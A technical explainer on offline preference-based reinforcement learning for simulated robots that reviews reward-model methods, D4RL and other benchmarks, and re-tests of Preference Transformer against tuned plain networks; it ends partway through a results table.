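# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning and benchmarks that barely need the preference labels

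## Learning a robot policy from recorded data and comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually for a simulated robot, from a fixed set of recordings and a list of judgements about which of two recorded clips is better. The judgements replace the reward function, the formula that in ordinary reinforcement learning scores each step by how well the task is going. Researchers rank these methods by how well the trained controllers do on standard tasks. However, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that on many of those tasks the same training does about as well with a reward of zero at every step, so a method can score well on them without learning from the preferences.

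The method exists because reward functions are hard to write. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of stable walking, for which a designer has to combine speed, energy use and upright posture into one number. Picking the better of two clips is easier. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks could learn control tasks from such comparisons, but their simulated robots kept acting and producing new clips throughout training. The offline version uses only clips recorded beforehand. Shin and colleagues argue that trial and error on a physical robot can be unsafe and that an accurate enough simulator may not exist, whereas existing clips only need replaying.

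### Recordings without rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states and actions. In Maze2D, a benchmark task in which a ball has to reach a fixed spot in a maze, the state $s$ is four numbers (the ball's position and velocity along two axes) and the action $a$ is a push along each axis. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state; for a robot, it is the controller. After each action the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the step a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a run. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

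$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and cannot try new actions. The preference-based variant also removes the reward $r$. In the standard setting, as Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) define it in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, the learner has reward-free recordings from one or more earlier policies, plus labelled comparisons on some of them. Each comparison is between two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, which are short clips of consecutive states and actions. The preference label $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge prefers $\sigma^0$,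 and 0.5 for a tie.

The benchmarks' designers wrote a true reward for each task, but the learner never sees it. After training, the experimenter runs the finished policy in a simulator and adds up the true reward it earns. That total depends on the recordings and the offline algorithm as well as the labels, so a policy can score well without good labels.

### From comparisons to a reward function

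Most methods work in two stages: they fit a reward function to the labels, then hand it to an ordinary offline algorithm.

The first step is to choose which pairs of segments to compare. Kim and colleagues draw between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset uniformly at random from the recordings, with segments of 100 steps, or about three seconds of video. Shin and colleagues train several reward models from different random starting points and query the pair on which the models disagree most. They measure disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that rank one segment higher, so it peaks at 0.25 when the models split evenly. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, insert each new segment into a ranked list by binary search. A list of 100 segments takes fewer than 600 answers and yields all 4,950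 possible pairs, but the judge sees fewer distinct clips.

The labels come from a person or from a program. Kim and colleagues, for example, watched both clips themselves and ranked a hopping robot lower if it landed unsteadily, even when it had travelled further. Many experiments instead use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. These labels require no human effort, but they are computed from the benchmark's own reward, and a person might have answered differently.

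Next comes the reward model $\hat r$, a neural network that gives each recorded step a number. The usual link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ over a segment. Then

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)}+e^{R(\sigma^0)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^0))}},$$

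and training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small, averaged over all labelled pairs. With $P_1$ as shorthand for the probability above, the loss on one pair is

$$L=-y\ln P_1-(1-y)\ln(1-P_1).$$

Suppose the rewards sum to 3 over $\sigma^1$ and to 2 over $\sigma^0$. The model then gives $\sigma^1$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ of being preferred. If the judge did prefer $\sigma^1$, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$, and a training step slightly widens the gap between the sums. If the judge preferred $\sigma^0$, the loss is 1.313 and the correction is stronger. If the judge called a tie, the loss is 0.813 and falls as the two sums get closer.

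Only the difference between the sums enters the formula. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.731, and Choi and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward does not change the probabilities. For segments of equal length, the labels therefore cannot determine the reward's overall level. This does no harm if every run lasts equally long. If a run can end early, as when a robot falls over, a positive constant on every step favours staying up, and a negative one favours ending quickly. The comparisons do not determine which of these the policy will face. They do not fix the reward's scale either, because once a model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten lowers the loss further. A common remedy is to pass the output through a tanh function, which keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1.

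The formula also assumes that the judge weighs every step of a clip equally and, in the usual Markovian reward model, that a step's worth depends only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues' transformer drops both assumptions.

Once the reward model is fitted, the experimenter uses it to label every recorded step in the dataset with a predicted reward. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the relabelled data exactly as it would on true rewards. Much of this labelling is extrapolation. For example, Kim and colleagues collected 100 comparisons for each of their medium-expert locomotion datasets, which have about two million steps. Each comparison used two 100-step segments, so the comparisons covered at most 20,000 steps, or one per cent of the dataset.

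Some newer methods skip the reward model. Yang and colleagues first train a family of policies, indexed by a vector of numbers, on the recordings alone, then use the labels to search for the vector that best fits the preferences. They argue that a reward model fitted to few labels overfits. The two-stage pipeline is still more common, however, and most of the evidence about benchmarks concerns it.

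### Pessimism and the offline algorithms

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the discounted return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They compute the value of a step as its reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Offline, the choice of best action can be wrong because the network also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded in that state, and some estimates will be too high. Suppose the recorded action is worth 10, and an unrecorded action is worth 5 but estimated at 14. The algorithm selects the unrecorded action and uses 14 to compute the value of the previous step. A robot that could act would try the action, get a return of 5 and correct the estimate, but with fixed recordings the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier steps.

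Offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means giving low value to actions and states that the data does not cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the common idea as optimising a lower bound on performance, with a penalty on actions that lead outside the data support (the states and actions that occur in the recordings). Algorithms impose this penalty quite differently, and five methods recur in the experiments on preference benchmarks.

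Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, as one would train a classifier. It uses no reward, value estimates or penalty. Because its score comes from the recordings alone, it is the natural baseline.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR; Peng et al., 2019) also copies recorded actions, but gives better ones more weight. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action minus the average value of the state. Each action gets the weight $e^{A/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how selective the copying is. At $\beta=1$, an action with advantage 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with advantage −1. If the reward is zero everywhere, all advantages are zero, so the weights are equal and AWR is the same as behaviour cloning.

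Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, does not evaluate unrecorded actions. It sets the value of a state to a kind of average over the recorded actions, weighted towards the higher values, so the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then copies recorded actions with exponential weights much like those of AWR. Li and colleagues class this as behaviour regularisation, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and count IQL among the methods without explicit pessimism.

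Conservative Q-learning (CQL) still searches over all actions but changes how their values are learned. An extra term in the loss lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy would pick and raises those of actions in the data. This makes the policy less likely to choose unrecorded actions.

Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) trains two networks against each other. It trains the critic, which estimates values, to agree with the recorded transitions while giving the current policy the lowest possible value relative to the recorded behaviour. It then trains the actor, which is the policy, to score higher under the critic's estimates. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC is pessimistic in their formal sense; they include IQL and CQL in their experiments because these are popular with practitioners.

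### D4RL and what its scores mean

According to Choi and colleagues, most papers on offline preference learning test their methods on D4RL. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of recordings, each with a simulator for scoring learned policies. In its best-known tasks, a simulated body has to move forward. Hopper has one leg, walker2d has two, and halfcheetah is a two-legged runner. Runs of hopper and walker2d end when the robot reaches a bad state such as a fall, while every halfcheetah run lasts 1,000 steps. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 until then. Maze2D uses the same style of maze with a ball instead of the robot. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to move objects such as a microwave door and a kettle into a target arrangement.

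| D4RL data | How the recordings arose | Steps in the original release |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | A policy with random network weights | 1,000,000 |
| Locomotion, medium | One partly trained policy | 1,000,000 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | Everything stored while training up to the medium level | hopper 200,920; halfcheetah 101,000; walker2d 100,930 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker behaviour | 2,000,000 |
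| AntMaze | A planner sets waypoints for a trained walking policy | 1,000,000 |
| Maze2D | A planner sets waypoints for a simple controller, with random goals | 1,000,000 to 4,000,000 by maze size |
| Kitchen, complete | People perform all the required subtasks in order | 3,680 |
| Kitchen, partial and mixed | People perform various subtasks, not all of them relevant | 136,950 each |

The maze and kitchen data test whether an algorithm can stitch pieces of different recordings into a route or sequence that no single recording shows. Fu and colleagues included the locomotion tasks for consistency with earlier work, and they cite a 2019 finding by Wu, Tucker and Nachum that simple baselines and newer algorithms performed similarly on the benchmark datasets of the time.

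D4RL reports a normalised score,

$$100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}},$$

so that 0 matches a policy acting at random and 100 matches an expert. On hopper the expert's return is 3,234.3 and the random one about −20. AWR's return of 1,149.5 on hopper-medium therefore becomes 35.9. Shin and colleagues print raw returns for their tests of trivial rewards, and their 1,152.1 for AWR with the true reward on the same data is about 36 on this scale.

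A score of 100 means different things in different tasks. In locomotion it is the performance of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm; in Maze2D it is that of the controller that produced the recordings; in AntMaze and Kitchen it is an estimate of the maximum score. An AntMaze score is therefore roughly the percentage of runs that reach the goal, and each of Kitchen's four subtasks is worth about 25 points. Locomotion scores can exceed 100. In the original D4RL results, behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and uses no reward, scored 111.9 on hopper-medium-expert, while CQL scored 98.7. But how well copying works can vary widely between datasets with the same label. On walker2d-medium-expert, behaviour cloning scored 6.4 and CQL 111.0.

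Versions matter as well. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default offline benchmark, but its data depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any longer. They regenerated several of its tasks, including AntMaze and Kitchen, on current software, and the new data is not identical to the old. Behaviour cloning reaches 97.7 on their smallest ant maze, against 65.0 in the original results, and 36.7 on a medium maze where it used to score 0. Part of that rise may come from reporting the best checkpoint of each training run. They also point to a different maze implementation and new planner runs. (Their account of the Kitchen data swaps two datasets: Fu and colleagues say that "partial" contains full solutions and "mixed" does not, Younis and colleagues the reverse.)

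For locomotion, Younis and colleagues recorded a separate collection with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times D4RL's on halfcheetah and 1.49 times on walker2d, so a score of 100 requires a higher return than it does in D4RL. On the new hopper data, behaviour cloning averages 95.4, IQL 94.8 and CQL 94.5. On walker2d, they average 85.0, 86.1 and 84.7. All six algorithms tested are within two points of each other on hopper, probably because each dataset comes from an agent at a single skill level, which leaves few differences in quality for a reward function to distinguish. A preference method tested on such data could learn from the labels very well or very badly without its score changing much.

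### Robomimic and Meta-World

Robomimic is a set of manipulation tasks for robot arms, scored by success rate. People recorded most of its data by controlling the arms remotely. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator (proficient-human, or PH, data) and 300 per task from six operators of mixed skill, 50 each (multi-human, or MH, data). For the two easiest tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can into a bin, they added machine-generated data from checkpoints of a learning agent.

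Behaviour cloning lifted the cube in every evaluation run when trained on either kind of human data. On the can task it succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time with PH data and 86.0 per cent with MH data, while CQL succeeded only 38.0 and 22.0 per cent of the time, even though it had the true task-completion reward. Mandlekar and colleagues also built a diagnostic set that pairs a success with a failure from each starting position, where one would expect a reward to help most. On that set, behaviour cloning succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time and CQL 6.0 per cent. A poor Robomimic result can therefore arise because the offline algorithm learns badly from human data, however good the labels were.

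Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for one simulated arm, including pushing, opening drawers and picking up objects. According to McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) in *Meta-World+*, it was originally meant for research on agents that learn many tasks at once or adapt quickly to new ones. Its measure is again the success rate. Meta-World comes with a simulator and scripted policies that solve the tasks, but each research group makes its own recordings, so two papers that report Meta-World results may share no data. Li and colleagues generated 110 runs per task, 10 from the scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with random noise added. Younis and colleagues recorded 50 runs per task from the scripted policies alone, nearly all of them successful.

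They may not share a reward function either, because a new set of rewards overwrote the old one at some point after the first release. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. McLean and colleagues trained the same multi-task methods online under both versions. On a set of ten tasks, the success rate of one method, PaCo, was 26.2 per cent with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new. In a preference experiment, the version would affect the baseline trained on the true reward, and it could also change the labels from a scripted teacher, which computes them from that same reward.

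## Transformer reward models: design, first results and re-tests

Kim and colleagues doubted the usual Markovian reward model's assumption that people judge a clip one step at a time and weight every step equally. A person watches a clip from start to finish, so early events can affect how they rate later ones. People also give striking moments a lot of weight. Kim and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which video-game players reacted more slowly and moved their eyes more when a large reward or penalty was at stake.

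Preference Transformer is a reward model in which the reward for a step can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and some steps can count for more than others. In 2023 it scored far above a plain feed-forward network in mazes and on one of the hopping-robot datasets. When other groups retrained the plain network, sometimes on the very same labels, the lead usually shrank or disappeared.

### From a clip to a preference probability

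A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences. Its basic operation, attention, computes a new vector for each element as a weighted average over elements of the sequence. The weights depend on the elements' content. Preference Transformer uses attention in two stages.

The first stage is a causal transformer of the kind used in GPT language models. For a clip of $H$ steps, it converts each state and each action into a vector, giving $2H$ vectors. It adds a learned position code to each vector, and the state and action of the same step share a code. The transformer then outputs one vector $x_t$ for each step $t$. Because it is causal, $x_t$ summarises only steps 1 to $t$. The network is small by the standards of language models, with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers.

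The second stage, the preference attention layer, turns each $x_t$ into a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a number $\hat r_t$, which is the reward for the step. Because $x_t$ summarises the clip so far, $\hat r_t$ depends on the whole history $(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)$.

The queries and keys determine how much each step counts. For every pair of steps $i$ and $t$, the layer computes an attention weight

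$$\alpha_{it}=\frac{e^{\langle q_i,k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}e^{\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle}},$$

so that the weights in each row $i$ sum to 1. This layer is not causal, and the row for an early step can put weight on a later one. Each row gives a weighted average of the rewards, $z_i=\sum_t\alpha_{it}\hat r_t$, and the score of the clip is the mean of these $H$ averages. Swapping the order of summation gives

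$$\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\alpha_{it}\Big)\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t .$$

The importance weight $w_t$ is therefore the average attention that step $t$ receives from all the steps in the clip. It depends on the full clip, including what happens after $t$. The preference probability is the Bradley-Terry formula with weighted sums in place of plain ones:

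$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{e^{\sum_t w^1_t\hat r^1_t}}{e^{\sum_t w^1_t\hat r^1_t}+e^{\sum_t w^0_t\hat r^0_t}} .$$

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. The judge gives one answer per pair of clips, and the network learns both the rewards and the weights from those answers.

Kim and colleagues present the older model as a special case in which the reward does not depend on history and every weight equals 1. The attention layer cannot produce that case exactly, because its weights sum to 1 over the clip. With equal weights of $1/H$, it gives the mean reward instead of the sum, but the network can compensate by scaling its rewards. Because the weights sum to 1 in both clips, adding a constant to every reward raises both scores equally, so the labels do not determine the overall level of the reward. The same is true of a plain network.

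### What the policy learner receives

Recordings can be much longer than the 100-step labelled clips. To label step $t$, Kim and colleagues feed the network the $H$ transitions that end at $t$ and keep only the last reward, $\hat r_t$. With $H = 100$, the window for step 250 covers steps 151 to 250. They do not use the importance weights when labelling steps, and they list using them in policy training as future work.

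A three-step example shows what leaving them out can do. Suppose that an ant robot walks towards its goal for two steps and then flips over, and that the network gives these steps the rewards 1, 1 and −2. Let the attention weights be

$$\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.2&0.4\\0.1&0.3&0.6\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The column averages are $w=(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$, so the flip counts three times as much as either of the other steps. The clip's score is $0.2+0.2-1.2=-0.8$. In a second clip, the ant barely moves and gets −0.1 at every step, so its score is −0.1 for any weights that sum to 1. The model predicts that the second clip is preferred with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.7})=0.67$, which is the desired result if the judge dislikes flips.

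The offline algorithm, however, receives the rewards without the weights. Over these three steps the flipping ant's rewards sum to $1+1-2=0$ and the idle ant's to −0.3, so the clip that the preference model ranks lower has the higher return. To fit the same label, a plain network that gave rewards of 1 for the first two steps would have to give the flip a reward below −2.3, and the policy would be trained on that larger penalty. These numbers are invented, and trained models may rarely produce such reversals. In the two AntMaze clips that Kim and colleagues plot, the weights spike when the ant turns towards the goal or flips, but the reward also rises near the goal and drops after the flip.

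The reward model and the policy also differ in how much history they use. The transformer's reward depends on earlier steps, but IQL, the offline algorithm in these experiments, assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action, and its policy takes only the current state as input. Two visits to the same state can therefore get different rewards because of history that the policy does not receive. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call this combination theoretically inconsistent. Kim and colleagues tried giving the policy and value networks some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to the state. The average score with transformer rewards fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They suspect the cause is IQL's settings, which its designers had tuned for the ordinary case. One extra number also provides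 very little history. The scores that made the method known come from a policy that takes only the current state as input.

### The 2023 benchmark results

Kim and colleagues compared three reward models using preference labels they provided themselves. The Markovian model is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The LSTM model is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step. Early and colleagues proposed this architecture in 2022 for predicting returns. The LSTM's rewards depend on history, but the model sums them with equal weight. Kim and colleagues trained IQL with rewards from each of the three models and, in a fourth set of runs, with the benchmark's true reward. Each score is a mean over eight runs. The manipulation tasks come from Robomimic and run in the Robosuite simulator.

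| Dataset | Labels | True reward | Markovian | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-medium-play | 100 | 73.9 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 100 | 68.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| antmaze-large-play | 1,000 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 1,000 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| AntMaze average | | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 500 | 83.1 | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 |
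| hopper-medium-expert | 100 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 500 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 100 | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 |
| Locomotion average | | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| lift, proficient-human | 100 | 96.8 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| lift, multi-human | 500 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| can, proficient-human | 100 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
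| can, multi-human | 500 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 |
| Robosuite average | | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer scored highest of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve datasets, and its average in locomotion was within a point of the true reward's. Kim and colleagues concluded that modelling history and critical events makes reward learning much more effective.

The transformer's average lead is uneven across datasets. In AntMaze it beats the Markovian model by at least 13 points on every dataset. In locomotion, hopper-medium-replay accounts for 73 of the 85 points separating the two models in total. The Markovian model's score of 11.6 there has a standard deviation of 30.3, roughly what one good run and seven failures would produce. The two models are nearly level on both walker2d datasets. On the manipulation tasks the average gap is under two points, and on one of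 them, the can task, behaviour cloning had already scored higher in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments than any column in the table.

On walker2d-medium-expert, three very different reward models and the true reward all score between 107 and 111. Each model may have learned the task from 100 labels, or IQL may reach about 108 on this data with almost any reward, in which case the labels made no measurable difference to the score. Running IQL on the same data with a zero, random or reversed reward would distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues did not run such a wrong-reward control on any dataset. The low scores need this control as much as the high ones. Without knowing what IQL scores on hopper-medium-replay with a reward of zero, one cannot tell whether the Markovian model learned too little from the labels or learned something harmful.

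They did repeat the comparison with labels from a scripted teacher.

| Average score | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

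With scripted labels, the transformer's lead over the plain network falls to half a point in locomotion and almost nothing in manipulation. This fits the argument for the design, because a scripted teacher adds up Markovian rewards with equal weight. Its labels therefore match the plain network's assumptions, while human labels may not. The AntMaze result fits less well. The lead there remains 24 points, even though the teacher's judgements don't depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that history still helps the transformer produce a better-shaped reward. A simpler possibility is that their plain network was undertrained or badly tuned.

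### Re-tests on the same labels

Hejna and Sadigh trained the plain network again on Kim and colleagues' human labels, as a baseline for their own method. They tuned it carefully and used data augmentation to multiply the training examples, cutting shorter pieces out of each labelled clip during training and giving them the clip's label. This suits a Markovian model, whose reward for a step is the same wherever the clip begins, but Hejna and Sadigh consider it inapplicable to models that use history.

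In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) retrained both the plain network and the transformer for the four locomotion datasets, again using Kim and colleagues' labels.

| Dataset | Markovian, original | Markovian, tuned by Hejna and Sadigh | Markovian, Gao re-run | Transformer, original | Transformer, Gao re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
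| hopper-medium-replay | 11.6 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 57.8 | 103.0 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 78.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 72.1 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 90.8 | 110.1 | 102.2 |
| Locomotion average | 62.4 | 87.8 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Robosuite average | 72.8 | 79.7 | not run | 74.7 | not run |

The tuned plain network averages 87.8 in locomotion and 79.7 in manipulation. Both averages are higher than the transformer's and than those Kim and colleagues got with the true reward. The plain network beats the transformer on five of the eight datasets. Hejna and Sadigh count about 350,000 parameters for the whole method with a plain network and 2.9 million with Preference Transformer.

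This comparison was also uneven, because Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from the original paper, so only the baseline benefited from their tuning. They used five runs, and the standard deviation on hopper-medium-replay is 35.0. They did not test AntMaze, where the transformer's lead had been largest. Still, the labels and recordings were the same as before. One group's plain network scored 11.6 on hopper-medium-replay and another's scored 70.2, so the original gap on that dataset cannot be a measure of what history adds.

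Gao and colleagues' comparison is fairer because one group trained both models. The transformer leads by 2.9 points on average, compared with 21.3 originally. It wins on hopper-medium-replay and walker2d-medium-expert but loses on the other two, and some of the standard deviations exceed 20 points. Gao and colleagues also report that choices such as how to normalise the learned reward can significantly change the results. This is plausible because the labels don't determine the reward's level or scale, so each implementation has to set them. For example, Kim and colleagues rescale the learned rewards using the returns of the best and worst recordings in the dataset.

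Hejna and Sadigh found that results also vary with how long the reward network trains. In a separate test, both too few and too many training steps led to worse policies. Choosing the right number normally requires holding out some labels, which are hard to spare when there are only 100.

Scores differ between papers even when IQL is trained with the true reward. On hopper-medium-expert, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 73.6, with a standard deviation of 41.5, while *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reported 107.4 on the dataset of the same name. This 34-point difference between two implementations involves no preference learning, yet it is larger than most of the differences between reward models in these tables.

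### Crowdsourced labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues also collected many more labels. They paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning, showed them worked examples, and discarded labels from those who disagreed too often with an expert set. This produced 2,000 comparisons of 200-step clips for each locomotion dataset, whereas Kim and colleagues had 100 to 500 comparisons of 100-step clips. They then trained a plain network and a transformer modelled on Kim and colleagues', and used the rewards with IQL, CQL and TD3+BC, an offline actor-critic method with a behaviour-cloning term added. The tasks included Adroit, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each entry below gives the plain network's average and then the transformer's, over three runs per dataset.

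| Offline algorithm | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets | Adroit, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 / 69.1 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| CQL | 50.1 / 55.7 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| TD3+BC | 51.9 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 25.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, particularly on tasks with sparse rewards. Eight of the nine comparisons favour it, but there are only three runs per dataset, and single datasets again account for much of the difference. On hammer-expert, IQL scores 91.2 with the plain network and 126.5 with the transformer, which makes up more than four-fifths of the gap in the Adroit average. In locomotion with IQL, the plain network leads only because of hopper-medium-replay, where it scores 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Without that dataset, the transformer would lead by about three points.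 In 2023, the same dataset supplied most of the transformer's lead.

The AntMaze scores are the most informative because Hejna and Sadigh left that task out. On the four mazes that both studies used, the transformer with IQL averages 51.1, close to the 49.4 that Kim and colleagues reported. But the plain network averages 51.7, far above the 20.2 they reported for it.

More labels, or different people giving them, might explain some of the plain network's improvement, but they cannot easily explain all of it. With scripted labels, which involve no people, Kim and colleagues' plain network averaged 26.3 on these mazes and Yuan, Hao and colleagues' averaged 57.5. The remaining possible explanations for that gap are the number of labels and the implementation.

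A plain network might also manage in AntMaze because it may not need history to apply the judges' criteria. Kim and colleagues told the judges to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. The state in AntMaze includes the body's position, orientation and velocity, so a network could in principle detect either problem from a single step. History is indispensable for other goals, such as the double backflip that Kim and colleagues taught a hopper, where the reward depends on the number of rotations so far. The standard benchmark tasks don't include goals of this kind.

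### Recordings longer than the training clips

In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried transformer rewards in their own method, which combines value learning with imitation of high-return recordings. On the medium-replay versions of the three locomotion tasks, using crowdsourced labels, policies trained on the transformer's rewards did worse than those trained on a plain network's, and their scores fluctuated more during training. Tu and colleagues kept the plain network.

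To find out why, they plotted both rewards over one 712-step hopper recording that ends in a fall. The plain network's reward follows the jumps, the landings and the fall. The transformer's reward barely responds to them, and it repeats every 200 steps for the first 600 steps.

Tu and colleagues attribute the 200-step cycle to the position codes. The network learns a code for each position in a clip, but its training clips have only 200 steps, so it has no trained codes for later positions. If it is given a whole 1,000-step recording, its outputs after step 200 are unreliable. One workaround is to cut the recording into five 200-step pieces and label each separately. But each piece then starts again at position 1 with no history, so the reward depends on where in the piece a step falls, and the pattern repeats every 200 steps.

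The criticism applies to this way of labelling more than to the architecture. Kim and colleagues' sliding window never exceeds the length of the training clips, and it does not reset. Once a recording is longer than the window, every reward comes from the window's last position, with a full window of history before it. This takes more computation, because labelling a million steps requires a million windows, whereas 200-step pieces would require only 5,000. Tu and colleagues' plot therefore shows how easily a transformer reward can go wrong in a pipeline that looks reasonable, but it does not estimate how the original procedure would have performed on the same labels.

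A smaller mismatch between training and labelling remains even with the sliding window. The training loss uses the rewards at every position in the clip, including the first, which has no history, while nearly all the rewards used for labelling come from the last position.

### Later sequence models

Gao and colleagues' own method makes the reward for a step depend on what follows it. They motivate this with an example in which one action is a gamble that leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In their small set of labelled clips, the gamble happens to lead to the good state in three clips out of five. A Markovian model may then attribute the good outcome to the gamble itself. They trained such a model 500 times from different starting points. All 500 trained models predicted every label correctly,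 but almost half assigned the gamble a higher reward than the safe action.

To fix this, they first train a network on the unlabelled recordings to compress the $k$ steps after any point into a short vector $z$. They then fit a reward $\hat r(s,a,z)$ to the labels, so that the gamble is rewarded only when its outcome is good. Finally, to label the dataset, they sample many possible futures $z$ for each state and action, with probabilities estimated from the recordings, and average the reward over them. Nine out of ten futures in the gamble are bad, so its average reward is low. The final reward depends only on state and action, as IQL assumes, and labelling requires no window or position code.

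On the four locomotion datasets, this method averages 90.0, against 77.7 for Gao and colleagues' plain network and 80.6 for their transformer. Its advantage over Hejna and Sadigh's tuned plain network, which averages 87.8, is about two points. The method has a larger advantage on Adroit's pen task with recordings from people, where it scores 70.9, against 14.1 for the plain network and 11.2 for the transformer. Copying the preferred clips without a reward model scores 36.4 on this task, which is better than both standard reward models.

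Researchers have also used transformer reward models without fixed datasets. *MAPL* (2026) trains one for walking robots on pairs of whole runs. Each run is reduced to a fixed number of evenly spaced states, so the input stays the same size however long the run is. Because the robots keep producing new runs during training, the results are not direct evidence about the offline benchmarks.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent claims for sequence models in the offline setting in *PrefMoE*. They start from PrefMMT, a 2025 model that processes states and actions in separate streams and then lets each attend to the other. PrefMoE replaces the final stage with four parallel versions, called experts, and a small network that weights each expert's reward using the whole clip. The idea is that crowd workers apply different standards, which a single model has to average. At labelling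 time, PrefMoE uses a sliding window, as Kim and colleagues do. IQL then trains the policies.

| Average score | Markovian | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 6 datasets | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
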